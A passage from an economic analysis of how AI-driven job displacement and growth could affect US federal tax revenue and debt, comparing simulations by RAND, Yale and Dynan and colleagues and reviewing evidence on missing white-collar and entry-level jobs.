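| $100,000 | $13,170 | $15,300 | $28,470 | $22,607 |
| $200,000 | $36,734 | $28,678 | $65,412 | $45,011 |

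One job at $200,000 pays the same total wages as five at $40,000, but it brings in $36,734 of income tax, compared with $13,100 from the five. The five jobs bring in slightly more payroll tax, because part of the $200,000 salary is above the Social Security ceiling. Counting both taxes, the government loses $65,412 if the one job disappears and $43,700 if the five do, so each dollar of the higher salary yields about 50% more tax. The gap is wider for parents, because a low-paid worker with three or more children can claim an earned income tax credit of up to $8,231, which may wipe out their income tax.

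In the last column, the government collects slightly more tax when a $40,000 job turns into profit, but almost a third less when a $200,000 job does. Whether the shift to profits reduces revenue could therefore depend on which jobs AI takes. Dynan and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote, saying that low-paid workers' average income tax rate may be close to the rate on capital or below it. The column leaves out the tax shareholders pay, but it also assumes that the software is free and the company has no new deductions. If the effective tax rate on profit were 15 percent, the government would collect about $6,500 from the profit that replaces the $40,000 job, less than it collects from the wages.

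The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours fast adoption of AI, has argued that eliminating half of all high-wage jobs would reduce inequality. That may be true, but it would cost a government that relies on income tax more than almost any other way of reducing inequality.

The simple formula also ignores that people who lose good jobs usually find work again. When someone's pay falls 40 percent, from $100,000 to $60,000, the tax on their work falls by half. Dynan and colleagues cite many studies showing that earnings stay low for years after a job loss. In one study they cite, by Braxton and Taska, technological change explains nearly half of the average drop in earnings, because people whose skills no longer fit the new jobs in their occupation take lower-paid work in other occupations.

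Another study they cite, by Manning and Aguirre, finds that the workers most exposed to AI are on average better placed to switch occupations, though millions would still struggle, many of them in clerical and administrative jobs. If that holds, the people who get stuck will often be those who paid little income tax, and many well-paid workers will recover at least part of their salary. Bloomberg's step 1 could then affect many people but hurt the budget only modestly.

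### Where the saved wages go

Suppose a company eliminates a job that pays $100,000. It saves $107,650, including payroll tax, and the Treasury loses $28,470. The calculation so far assumes that all of the saving becomes profit, but it can go elsewhere.

The company might give the saving to its remaining staff. It exactly covers a $10,000 raise, with payroll tax, for each of ten colleagues who also earn $100,000. Every dollar of those raises falls in the 22 percent bracket and carries 15.3 percent payroll tax, so the Treasury collects $37,300, almost a third more than it lost. The Treasury gains because part of the lost salary was taxed at lower rates. Dynan and colleagues apply the same logic to a scenario where the richest fifth of households receive all the gains from AI. They tax the extra income at 25.9 percent instead of the 20.6 percent average for all households, and the budget comes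 out better than when everyone gains equally. AI that makes a smaller number of professionals far more productive might therefore raise income-tax revenue, whatever its effect on everyone else.

If competition instead forces the company to cut its prices, customers keep the $107,650 and the old salary drops out of the tax base, at least at first. ITIF argues, much as Citrini's critics do, that customers will spend the savings on other things and so create jobs elsewhere. This argument works as long as total dollar spending doesn't fall, because the money then becomes someone else's wages or profit.

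If total spending falls along with prices, the tax base shrinks even if the country produces as much as before. Price and Suresh treat this as a real danger when AI is cheap and widely available, and they recommend that governments prepare to support spending, but cautiously, to avoid adding too much debt. A central bank that keeps inflation near its target would prevent most of this loss, though it can't decide whether the income goes to workers or owners.

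### ITIF's case that growth restores revenue

Advocates of tax reform writing for Brookings have warned that even modest displacement could significantly strain public finances. ITIF answered this kind of warning in May 2026 with *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*. In it, Long (2026) argues that displaced workers will move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology, so the labour share will hold up. Long adds that even if the share slips, growth will soon bring revenue back.

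The second claim rests on a small model. ITIF starts with a labour share of 57 percent and federal revenue of $4.7 trillion, and assumes the economy grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024. For each later year, it lowers the labour share one point at a time, subtracts 17 percent of the lost labour income from revenue, and stops when revenue drops below $4.7 trillion. In the first year, the labour share has to fall to about 52 percent. If it stayed there, revenue would rise above $4.7 trillion again in the second year. To keep revenue below that level for a decade, the labour share would have to keep falling, to about 21 percent in year ten. Long calls this close to implausible, since by ITIF's figures the share has fallen by an average of 0.1 points a year over 73 years.

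Federal revenue is also about 17 percent of GDP, so under ITIF's rule the labour share can fall by as many percentage points as new output's percentage share of the larger economy. After ten years of growth at about 4.5 percent, the rate ITIF's figures imply, GDP is 55 percent larger and new output is 36 percent of it. The labour share can therefore fall 36 points, from 57 percent to 21 percent.

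Two inputs are hard to defend, and both make revenue look safer than it is. Growth of 4.5 percent includes inflation, and a government whose revenue rises only with prices can't buy anything more. With real growth of 2 percent, the threshold in year ten is 39 percent instead of 21. That would still be a huge fall in workers' share of the economy, but no longer a fall of more than half. The 17 percent labour rate is too low because it seems to be the income tax rate of a single worker on average pay, without payroll tax.

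ITIF's remaining simplification works against its own conclusion. The model subtracts the lost tax on wages but treats the new profits as tax-free. With all the errors corrected, and assuming 2 percent real growth and the illustrative rates of 26 and 15 percent, the labour share would have to fall to 53 percent in year one and 22 percent in year ten. These figures are close to ITIF's own because the errors happen to nearly cancel out.

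ITIF is about right on the question it asks. Unless growth stops, only a collapse in wages could keep real revenue below today's level for ten years. Its assumption that growth continues at the usual rate whatever happens to workers is weaker, because it rules out a slump like Citrini's. The labour share has long been stable, but that record is less reassuring about a technology that could do most kinds of work than about one that does a few. This is a reason to doubt the record as a guide, but it isn't evidence that the share will fall.

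### Revenue compared with what?

ITIF compares each year's revenue with revenue in year zero, so very little counts as a loss. If the labour share fell by one percentage point a year, to 47 percent in year ten, revenue in ITIF's model would reach about $6.6 trillion, 40 percent above where it started. With a steady labour share, it would have reached $7.3 trillion. The government would be about $730 billion a year short, or 1.7 percent of GDP, but none of that counts as erosion on ITIF's test. At the extreme, with the labour share at 21 percent, revenue would be the same $4.7 trillion as in year zero but would have fallen from 17 percent of GDP to 11 percent.

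A stricter test is revenue as a share of national income. Divide the formula by national income and growth disappears from it:

$$\frac{\text{revenue}}{\text{national income}} = b + (a-b)\,s$$

On this test, no amount of growth makes up for a lower labour share. Each point of national income that moves from wages to profits reduces annual tax revenue by 0.11 percent of national income for as long as tax rates stay the same. Growth does raise revenue a little in another way. The US government adjusts its income tax brackets for inflation but not for real growth, so people move into higher brackets as they get richer. Dynan and colleagues report that if productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year for 30 years, this would add only 0.14 percent of GDP to revenue. A fall of one and a quarter points in the labour share would cancel that gain.

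The right test depends on what the revenue has to pay for. Under US law, Social Security benefits rise with prices once people have retired, so revenue doesn't have to keep up with GDP to cover them. New retirees' benefits follow wages, so they would also grow more slowly if wages stagnated because owners took all the growth. But Dynan and colleagues find that defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other spending that Congress sets each year has shown none for six decades. Teachers and nurses also cost more as the rest of the country gets richer. The sensible test is therefore somewhere between ITIF's and the strict one, and probably closer to the strict one.

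Another problem with counting on growth to fill the gap is that official forecasts already include it. Muresianu, who is on the optimistic side of this debate, notes that the CBO's projections already assume productivity growth of 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year, and that AI might only help the economy reach that rate. Those same projections have the debt ratio, government debt divided by GDP, rising from 101 percent in 2026 to 175 percent three decades later. ITIF's model restores revenue through normal growth, but official forecasts already count that revenue and still show debt growing faster than GDP. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, goes further and argues that Congress can't rely even on exceptional growth to fix the deficit.

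### Rogoff's case that revenue will lag

Rogoff (2025) applies the stricter test of whether tax revenue rises in line with growth. He wrote that it may once have been reasonable to expect this, but that there is no reason to expect it of growth driven by AI. Capital can move across borders, and its owners are fewer and have more political influence than workers do. In *Kenneth Rogoff doubts that AI technology's contribution to tax revenues will outweigh massive adjustment costs* (2026), he adds that taxing capital is getting harder as wealth becomes more concentrated.

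He expects *s* to fall and doubts that governments will raise *b*. Other economists share at least the first worry. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) lists the shift from higher-taxed labour income to lower-taxed capital income among five forces that could together offset more than half of the budget gains from an AI boom. It also finds that GDP growth affects deficits far more than anything else in the model, which is closer to ITIF's emphasis.

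Much of the apparent conflict between ITIF and Rogoff arises because ITIF compares revenue with its earlier level, while Rogoff compares it with output. In the earlier case, output grows by a fifth, to 120, and the labour share falls from 60 to 54 percent. Revenue rises 16 percent, from 21.6 to 25.1. ITIF would say that growth has more than restored the tax base, and Rogoff would say that revenue has lagged behind output. At these tax rates, both are correct whenever the labour share falls and growth exceeds the break-even rate, which covers most plausible futures short of a slump.

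They do disagree about facts, including whether the labour share will fall much. ITIF expects displaced workers to find new jobs, as they did in the past. Rogoff allows that people might end up well paid for doing what AI and robots cannot, but doubts that workers can adapt as fast as AI seems to be moving. He writes that white-collar workers may prove more flexible than the factory workers who lost their jobs in recent decades, but that the change could still come faster than any before it. This is the same dispute as in step 1, and a formula that takes the labour share as given can't settle it.

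Rogoff thinks AI will probably widen deficits before it narrows them, partly because the transition will cost money, and he is at least as worried about spending as about revenue. Even if AI brings in more tax, he sees nothing to stop politicians from spending all of it and borrowing more, when interest rates, ageing and defence are already pushing up costs. In his view, being rich "has never been an obstacle to going bankrupt", and rich countries could have fixed their finances long ago if their leaders had found it politically convenient.

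## Simulations of the US federal budget

A formula with two tax rates leaves out most of a real budget, including the separate rules for pensions and health programmes and the interest on old debt. In 2026, RAND, Yale's Budget Lab, and Dynan and colleagues published simulations that include some of these details. Their results appear to conflict. In RAND's study, AI that replaces workers seriously damages federal revenue. In the other two, AI mostly leaves the government better off than it would otherwise have been. Most of the conflict comes from the groups' different starting assumptions.

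### The forecast without an AI boom

Simulations are usually compared with the CBO's forecast that the debt ratio will climb from 101 to 175 percent over three decades. According to Dynan and colleagues, that forecast already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in nonfarm businesses over the next ten years. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and its growth is the usual measure of technical progress. The CBO expects TFP growth to average 1.1 percent a year over the 30 years, and hasn't published an AI figure for the years after the first decade.

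A tenth of a point a year adds up to about 1 percent more output after ten years, so almost all the extra output from an AI boom would come on top of the official forecast. The forecast also wouldn't get much worse if AI raised output less than expected.

### Taxes on the jobs AI takes

Price and Suresh define four scenarios by whether people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or competition pushes the price down to what it costs to run the system. RAND ran the scenarios for two sizes of shock, one in which AI replaces all human labour and one in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce, or about 17 million people. According to Wenger, the researchers used RAND's budget model to estimate income tax, payroll tax and corporate tax receipts in each scenario.

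The effect of prices is less obvious. For example, a tax-preparation firm might charge households $1 million a year, pay $700,000 in wages, earn $200,000 in profit and spend the rest on rent. If an AI system that costs $50,000 a year to run could do all the work, a company with sole control of it could charge $950,000 and keep $900,000 as profit. The country would have as much taxable income as before, but all of it would be profit.

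If several companies offer equally good systems, competition drives the price towards $50,000, and households keep $950,000. Almost no taxable income remains. The wages are gone, as they were under the monopoly, but so is the old firm's profit, and the AI companies make almost none. Cheap AI leaves households much better off but the Treasury much worse off, because people don't pay income tax on the money they save from lower prices.

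The table shows roughly how large the effects would be if AI displaced 10 percent of workers. Its percentages are rough calculations from the previous section's illustrative tax rates, 26 percent on wages and 15 percent on capital income, and are not RAND's estimates. The calculations again start from national income of 100, wages of 60 and revenue of 21.6. They assume that the displaced workers earned average pay and that nothing else in the economy changes.

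| | AI at a monopoly price | AI at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find no new jobs | 6 moves from wages to profits; revenue falls 3 percent | 6 drops out of taxable income; revenue falls 7 percent |
| Displaced workers find similar jobs | Wages recover and owners keep 6 of new profit; revenue ends 4 percent higher | Wages recover; revenue ends where it started |

The worst case in the table, with cheap AI and no new jobs, costs the government about 1.6 percent of national income a year. If the displaced workers had earned twice the average, the losses in the top row would at least double, to 6 and 14 percent of revenue. RAND expects AI to hit well-paid workers hardest, so these larger figures are closer to what it expects.

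The bottom row shows where revenue settles once people are back at work, which takes time. Price and Suresh conclude that even if everyone found a job with similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession. Workers pay little tax while they search, and they spend less, which reduces other people's income. But government revenue normally recovers after a recession. In these two scenarios, AI disrupts the budget for a few years, and the decades of instability that Ramli describes would need another cause.

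If AI displaced all human labour and no new jobs appeared, revenue at the same tax rates would fall by 31 percent under monopoly pricing. If AI were sold at cost, the government could tax only the capital income that existed before, and revenue would fall by at least 72 percent. These results are not forecasts, but they show that the present tax system could fail even in a country that still produced everything it produces now, because so few of its taxes apply to anything except wages and profits.

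The estimates in the right-hand column hold only if total dollar spending falls along with prices, since otherwise households' savings become taxable income elsewhere. The monopoly column doesn't need that assumption, so its smaller losses are more believable.

### What faster growth does to the debt

Dynan and colleagues start from faster growth instead of lost jobs. They present their four scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, and give them no probabilities. The short names in the table are paraphrases, and the last column subtracts each result from the CBO's 175 percent.

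| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the baseline | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points lower | 136% |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth, as wages and capital income | 49 points lower | 126% |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The richest fifth, as wages and capital income | 49 points lower | 126% |
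| Gains to owners | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower | 126% |

Debt ends up below the baseline in every row, and above today's level in every row.

In the shared-gains scenario, AI raises total factor productivity growth in businesses outside farming from 1.1 to 1.6 percent a year. These businesses produce about three-quarters of GDP, so this directly adds 0.38 percentage points a year to GDP growth. Companies also invest more, and GDP is about 5 percent above the baseline after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 16 percent after thirty.

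Debt falls mostly because government spending, other than interest, grows more slowly than GDP. Dynan and colleagues attribute 30 of the 39 points to this slower growth, 7 to the combined effect of a larger GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 to higher revenue relative to GDP.

This is partly because economists measure both revenue and debt relative to GDP. In dollars, the Treasury collects a lot more, since GDP is 16 percent larger and revenue grows slightly faster than GDP. But revenue hardly changes as a share of GDP. Growth helps the budget because spending rises more slowly than GDP while revenue keeps up.

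It is doubtful that the government would really restrain spending like that. Some of the restraint comes from law, such as the rule that ties retired people's Social Security benefits to prices, but some comes from a forecasting convention. When the CBO simulates faster growth, it keeps spending on Medicare, the health programme for older people, unchanged for the first ten years and assumes that growth doesn't affect food assistance or subsidies for private health insurance. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which pays for defence, research and transport, falls from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056 in the scenarios with half a point of extra growth. The CBO's own method would have lowered it to 4.0 percent, but Dynan and colleagues softened that assumption.

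If Congress instead let all this spending rise with GDP, the 30 points would disappear. Debt would then end at 166 percent of GDP, only about 9 points below the baseline. Dynan and colleagues think something like this could happen and say the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". Rogoff predicts that politicians would spend whatever AI brings in, which would have much the same effect.

Interest rates are the other big uncertainty. The CBO expects them to rise by about as much as TFP growth does. If they didn't rise at all, debt after 30 years would be lower by a further 12 percent of GDP. Foreign investors who want a share of the boom could hold rates down, but heavy spending on computers and power stations could push them up.

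### How lightly the US taxes owners

Debt falls by 49 points in both the gains-to-owners and unequal-gains scenarios, even though the gains-to-owners scenario has twice as much extra growth. Owners pay less tax on the additional income than the richest fifth would pay on a mix of wages and profits, and this offsets the entire benefit of the faster growth.

On paper, the United States taxes capital income fairly heavily. The top rates are 21 percent on corporate profit, 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains and 37 percent on wages, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*. If a company earns $100 and pays $21 in tax, and its shareholder then pays 23.8 percent on the remaining $79, the government gets almost $40, which is roughly the Cato Institute's figure.

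Much capital income is never subject to both taxes at those rates. Dynan and colleagues arrive at 15 percent in several steps. They put the effective rate on capital gains at 9 percent, about a third of the average federal tax rate for the richest fifth, because owners pay nothing until they sell, and when they die, their heirs owe tax only on gains after the inheritance. Combining this 9 percent with the 21 percent corporate tax gives 28 percent.

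The 28 percent rate applies to income from assets people already own and to economic rent, which is profit above the return needed to make an investment worthwhile. New investments that earn only that return are taxed much less, because companies can deduct so much of their cost. The CBO puts the rate at about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings, and Dynan and colleagues use 10 percent as a rough average. They assume that half of AI's capital income is taxed at 28 percent and half at 10 percent, which averages 19 percent, and then subtract 4 points for tax evasion.

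The half-and-half split is a guess, and the tax rate depends heavily on it. The rate would be closer to 28 percent if a few AI companies earned monopoly profits, because most of the income would be economic rent, and closer to 10 percent if competition kept returns ordinary and the money went into chips and servers. RAND's question about prices therefore matters here too, and the answer is again that monopoly AI is easier to tax than competitive AI.

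To show how much the tax rate matters, Dynan and colleagues also calculated a version in which the richest fifth receive the extra income as both wages and profits and pay 25.9 percent tax on it. Growth and job losses are the same, but debt ends 94 percentage points below the baseline instead of 49. Debt would then be 81 percent of GDP, below today's level.

The 11-point difference in the tax rate leads to a 45-point difference in debt because it applies to a growing share of GDP. After 30 years, GDP is 35 percent larger than in the baseline, so the extra income makes up 26 percent of it. Taxing that income at 15 instead of 25.9 percent reduces annual revenue by 2.8 percent of GDP by then. The loss starts at zero and averages about 1.4 percent a year, which adds up to 42 percent of GDP over 30 years, before interest. Each additional percentage point of tax lowers the final debt ratio by roughly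 4 points. With the same technology and growth, the debt ratio would end near 147 percent at a tax rate of 10 percent and near 73 percent at a rate of 28 percent.

The comparison may understate the gap, because the 25.9 percent is an average over all the income of the richest fifth, including capital income. For the single worker earning $200,000 in the previous section, income and payroll taxes came to about 31 percent of what the job cost the employer.

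Korinek and Lockwood, writing for Brookings, imagine a more extreme case in which AI systems run AI companies and reinvest nearly all the surplus in data centres and power plants. The economy could then grow very fast while producing little taxable profit, so growth alone might not restore revenue. A 15 percent rate would be far too high in this case. They call the scenario hypothetical and use it to test how the tax system would cope.

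Iselin and Nunn's July study for Yale extends only to 2030. Axios reports that they simulated a slow and a rapid AI scenario under current tax law. Revenue in 2030 hardly changes in the slow scenario. The $216 billion gain comes from the rapid one, in which GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year and the labour share falls. That gain is about 4 percent of current annual federal revenue and about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit the CBO forecasts for 2030.

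That gain is small for such fast growth, judging by an estimate in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026). Based on the technology boom of the late 1990s, it finds that one extra point of productivity growth a year would raise revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036. A straight line between those figures gives about $316 billion for 2030. Growth in Yale's rapid scenario is more than a point above the 2 percent or so that forecasters usually expect, yet the revenue gain is a third smaller. The falling labour share probably explains much of the difference, though the two booms may also start at different times. Iselin told Axios that without big changes to the taxation of capital, the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table". That supports a weak form of step 3, in which profits bring in too little, but not Ramli's prediction, since revenue still rises.

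### What the job losses cost

Two of the scenarios include lost jobs, but the debt figures barely reflect them. In the job-losses scenario, unemployment rises by one percentage point over a decade and the share of adults in the labour force falls by one point. About 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time. By comparison, Chinese competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. Yet debt follows the same path as in the unequal-gains scenario, where nobody loses a job.

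This is because Dynan and colleagues assume that everyone else makes up for the missing work by working longer hours or becoming more skilled. *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a shorter version of their argument in World Commerce Review, concludes that displacement could hurt workers badly without changing the budget outlook by itself. That conclusion follows from the assumption, because if nobody made up for the lost work, GDP would be lower and debt would fall by less. Dynan and colleagues don't estimate by how much, and they leave out the benefits that unemployed people would claim.

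The gains-to-owners scenario has a bigger gap. By the end of the 30 years, machines have permanently replaced 6 percent of workers, or about 10 million people, and the money that paid their wages has become profit. Dynan and colleagues don't account for the lower tax rate on profit, so their simulation in effect still taxes this money as wages.

If those workers earned average pay, 3.6 percent of baseline GDP would have moved from wages to profits by the end. With wages taxed at 25.9 percent and profits at 15 percent, the lost tax would add about 5 percentage points to the debt ratio over 30 years, or about 10 if the workers earned twice the average. Debt would still end roughly 40 points below the baseline, so the omission doesn't overturn the result.

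The effect is small mainly because the job losses are slow. Ten million jobs over three decades is about 340,000 a year, or 0.2 percent of the workforce. RAND's scenario, in which 10 to 15 percent of working hours are displaced within 15 years, is three to five times as fast, although some of those people would find other work. The IMF groups assumed even faster losses, and Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that quicker changes would be more disruptive.

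An earlier model from Yale's Budget Lab, published in May, does estimate the fiscal cost of losing workers. With rapid productivity growth and full employment, the debt ratio stays about where it is now, reaching 100.3 percent in 2035, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). If many people leave the labour force and the government gives each of them $5,500 a year, roughly what unemployment benefits cost now, the ratio rises to about 108 percent.

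The benefits can account for only a small part of those 8 points. Payments of $5,500 a year to 10 million people for nine years come to about $500 billion, or little more than 1 percent of GDP in 2035. The rest presumably comes from people who no longer work, which shrinks the economy and reduces tax revenue. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, told Fortune (2026) that AI was unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree". Gimbel thinks the outcome depends on the size of the productivity gain and on how much the government has to spend in response.

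How much to pay displaced workers is a political choice. A payment of $5,500 a year is too little to live on, and American unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a worker's old wage, up to a cap, for only 26 weeks. If AI displaced RAND's 10 percent of the workforce, paying each of them $5,500 would cost about 0.3 percent of GDP a year. Paying each $20,000 would cost about 1.1 percent, which is more than the 0.7 percent of national income that the government would lose in tax if their wages turned into profits. Step 4 could therefore hurt the budget more than steps 2 and 3, but only if Congress approved generous payments.

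None of these figures describes a slump like the one in Citrini's scenario. Dynan and colleagues point out, without exploring it further, that demand could be weak for years if rich owners receive all the gains, because they save a large part of their income.

### Why the results differ

The next table compares the simulations with the five steps of the Bloomberg argument. "Assumed" means that the researchers built the step into the simulation, so their results aren't evidence for it.

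| Step | Price and Suresh | Dynan and colleagues | Iselin and Nunn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Office jobs go faster than people find comparable ones | Assumed in half of the scenarios | Slow job losses assumed in two scenarios | Not tested |
| 2. Total wages fall | Follows from the assumed job losses | Left out | Not tested; a lower labour share is assumed |
| 3. Other taxes don't make up the loss | Tested | Tested for new income only | Tested |
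| 4. Spending rises | Not tested | Tested for existing programmes, without help for displaced workers | Left out |
| 5. Governments fail to adapt | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

On step 5, budget analysts normally hold the law constant to see what it would lead to. None of these authors predicts that Congress will do nothing, and all of them discuss reforms. Dynan and colleagues also note that federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, so Congress has managed to keep it steady in the past.

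Growth explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. Price and Suresh consider the tax on wages that AI replaces, while Dynan and colleagues consider the tax on income that AI adds. Both effects could occur at once. In the gains-to-owners scenario, national income is 9 percent higher after ten years. Taxed at 15 percent, the additional profits would bring in revenue equal to 1.35 percent of baseline income. If AI also displaced 10 percent of workers on average pay and their wages became profit, the government would lose 0.66 percent of baseline income. Revenue would still be about 3 percent higher than without AI.

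If the displaced workers had earned twice the average, the loss would be 1.32, and growth would barely cover it. If they had also paid 31 percent tax instead of 26, as the single worker on $200,000 does, revenue would be 2 or 3 percent below the baseline. So even fast growth may not protect revenue if AI takes the best-paid jobs. Revenue would be even lower if AI were cheap, because the owners wouldn't earn the additional profit.

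There is a good argument that large job losses and fast growth go together. Companies replace staff when a machine does the work more cheaply, which frees people and money for other uses. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, includes this link in a model of the US economy up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is then unemployed and labour's share of income has dropped from 60 to 45 percent, but GDP is growing by 15 percent a year.

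They don't calculate what this would do to the budget. At the illustrative rates, a fall in the labour share from 60 to 45 percent reduces revenue by about 8 percent for a given national income, and a single year of 15 percent growth more than makes up for it. The Treasury could therefore do very well even if office workers did terribly, provided that owners actually paid 15 percent on their gains.

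AI that costs only slightly less to run than the people it replaces would be awkward for a government. Companies would still switch to it, so jobs would disappear, but the economy would gain little and there would be little new income to tax. Neither RAND's monopoly scenarios nor the growth scenarios describe this situation well. It might not last long, since the cost of running AI could keep falling.

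In three of the four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues simulate, all the gains go to the richest fifth. They did not simulate a possibility that is closer to Ramli's warning than any of the four, in which AI takes over work that highly paid people do now and narrows the gap between their wages and everyone else's. They cite research by Bloom and others on how this could happen, but left it out because they expect that more equal incomes would put less pressure on politicians to respond. It would probably be one of the worse outcomes for federal revenue, because income would move from people taxed at 25.9 percent to people taxed at much lower rates.

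## Whether office jobs and wages are falling

Employment records can show whether the job losses assumed in the budget simulations have started. In the United States, office employment has shrunk slowly since 2023 while other employment has grown. Most of the people missing out on office jobs are young workers, who would not have paid much income tax yet. There is therefore some evidence for step 1, although Ramli's argument is about well-paid jobs. There is very little evidence for step 2.

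### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November 2026, two American organisations, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would have produced. The country has about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if white-collar employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

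Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000. The other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that would have been added if the earlier trend had continued. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

Layoffs explain little of this. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". An employer can shrink an office without announcing anything by not replacing people who quit or retire. The researchers also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. That is a small drop; a share of 30 percent, for example, would have fallen to between 27.6 and 29.1 percent.

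RAISE US has a stake in the subject. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded it to help workers adapt to AI, with more than $500 million and partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its estimate may still be right, but the choice of trend deserves scrutiny because the 1.5 million figure depends on it. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, perhaps because the population was ageing, only about 400,000 jobs would be missing. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on any trend.

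The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, and that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence of an AI effect comes from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used its records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to compare people of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. An occupation counts as highly exposed if a language model could greatly speed up many of its tasks. They revised the paper in August 2026 and summarised the new results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

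Their main estimate is a 19 percent employment gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at those ages fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so the figure does not mean that one in five young office workers lost a job.

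The gap is still widening, up from 15 percent a year earlier. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, as in the Burning Glass study, and experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the declines in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where people use it as an assistant. Young workers have also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on practice.

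These findings fit an AI explanation well, but the study doesn't establish one, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the divergence is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

Humlum and Vestergaard found similar early-career declines in Denmark, but no strong link between the declines and whether a firm had adopted generative AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's review of this research. If AI were the cause, firms that adopted it should have cut back more than others. AI could still be responsible if employers stopped hiring because they expected it to do the work soon, or if staff used AI that their employer never bought. But those explanations were added after the finding, and the simplest reading is that something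 else is at least partly responsible.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, find no detectable effect on employment. They compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measure each one's exposure to AI by what people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do, and check whether the most exposed occupations diverged from the others after 2023. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the ADP study, because an occupation can hire far fewer 23-year-olds for a year or two without much change in its total staff.

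Pay has also fallen for new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment is 5 percentage points lower and earnings are 13 percent lower for graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, partly because more of them go into lower-paying sectors. The data seem to give some support to Georgieva's example of the young professional serving coffee. A single graduate earning $52,200 instead of $60,000 owes 19 percent less federal income tax, $4,084 instead of $5,020.

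### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

ChatGPT appeared in the same year the US central bank began raising interest rates sharply. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, especially for technology companies that rely on loans or patient investors, and these companies employ many of the workers most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether rates explained the gap by leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, and by controlling for how strongly rate increases affect different employers. The gap remained, and it kept widening long after rates peaked, although hiring can take a while to recover.

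Over-hiring is a good explanation for part of the Burning Glass result. Companies hired too many office workers during the pandemic boom and have been shedding the excess since. But that would only return employment to its earlier trend, not leave it 1.5 million below. Over-hiring could therefore account for the 700,000 jobs that disappeared, but not for the growth that didn't happen, unless the earlier trend was too steep a baseline. In the ADP data, exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers by November 2022, and then fell below it.

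Remote work is another possible explanation. Beginners are harder to train at a distance, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to this, according to McKinsey Quarterly. The gap in the ADP data also remains after controlling for remote work, but the two groups of researchers measure different things, so they could both be right. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* reports that unemployment has risen in parallel among young graduates and other young people. This fits poorly with the AI explanation, because a technology that does office work should hurt graduates more.

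People are also changing jobs less. Learning News' *External job moves slow as hiring thresholds rise* reports data from the research firm Revelio Labs that put entry-level mobility between employers about 40 percent below its 2019 level. When fewer people leave, fewer jobs open up for beginners, whether or not AI plays a part.

Offshoring is the hardest cause to rule out because employers can send abroad much the same work that they can give to a language model, which is work that people do on a screen and can describe in writing. None of the tests that Brynjolfsson and colleagues list in their summary measures offshoring directly. Controlling for remote work helps a little, because people can often do remote jobs from another country. AI may also make offshoring easier by improving translation and supervision, in which case the two causes would be difficult to separate even with perfect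 data.

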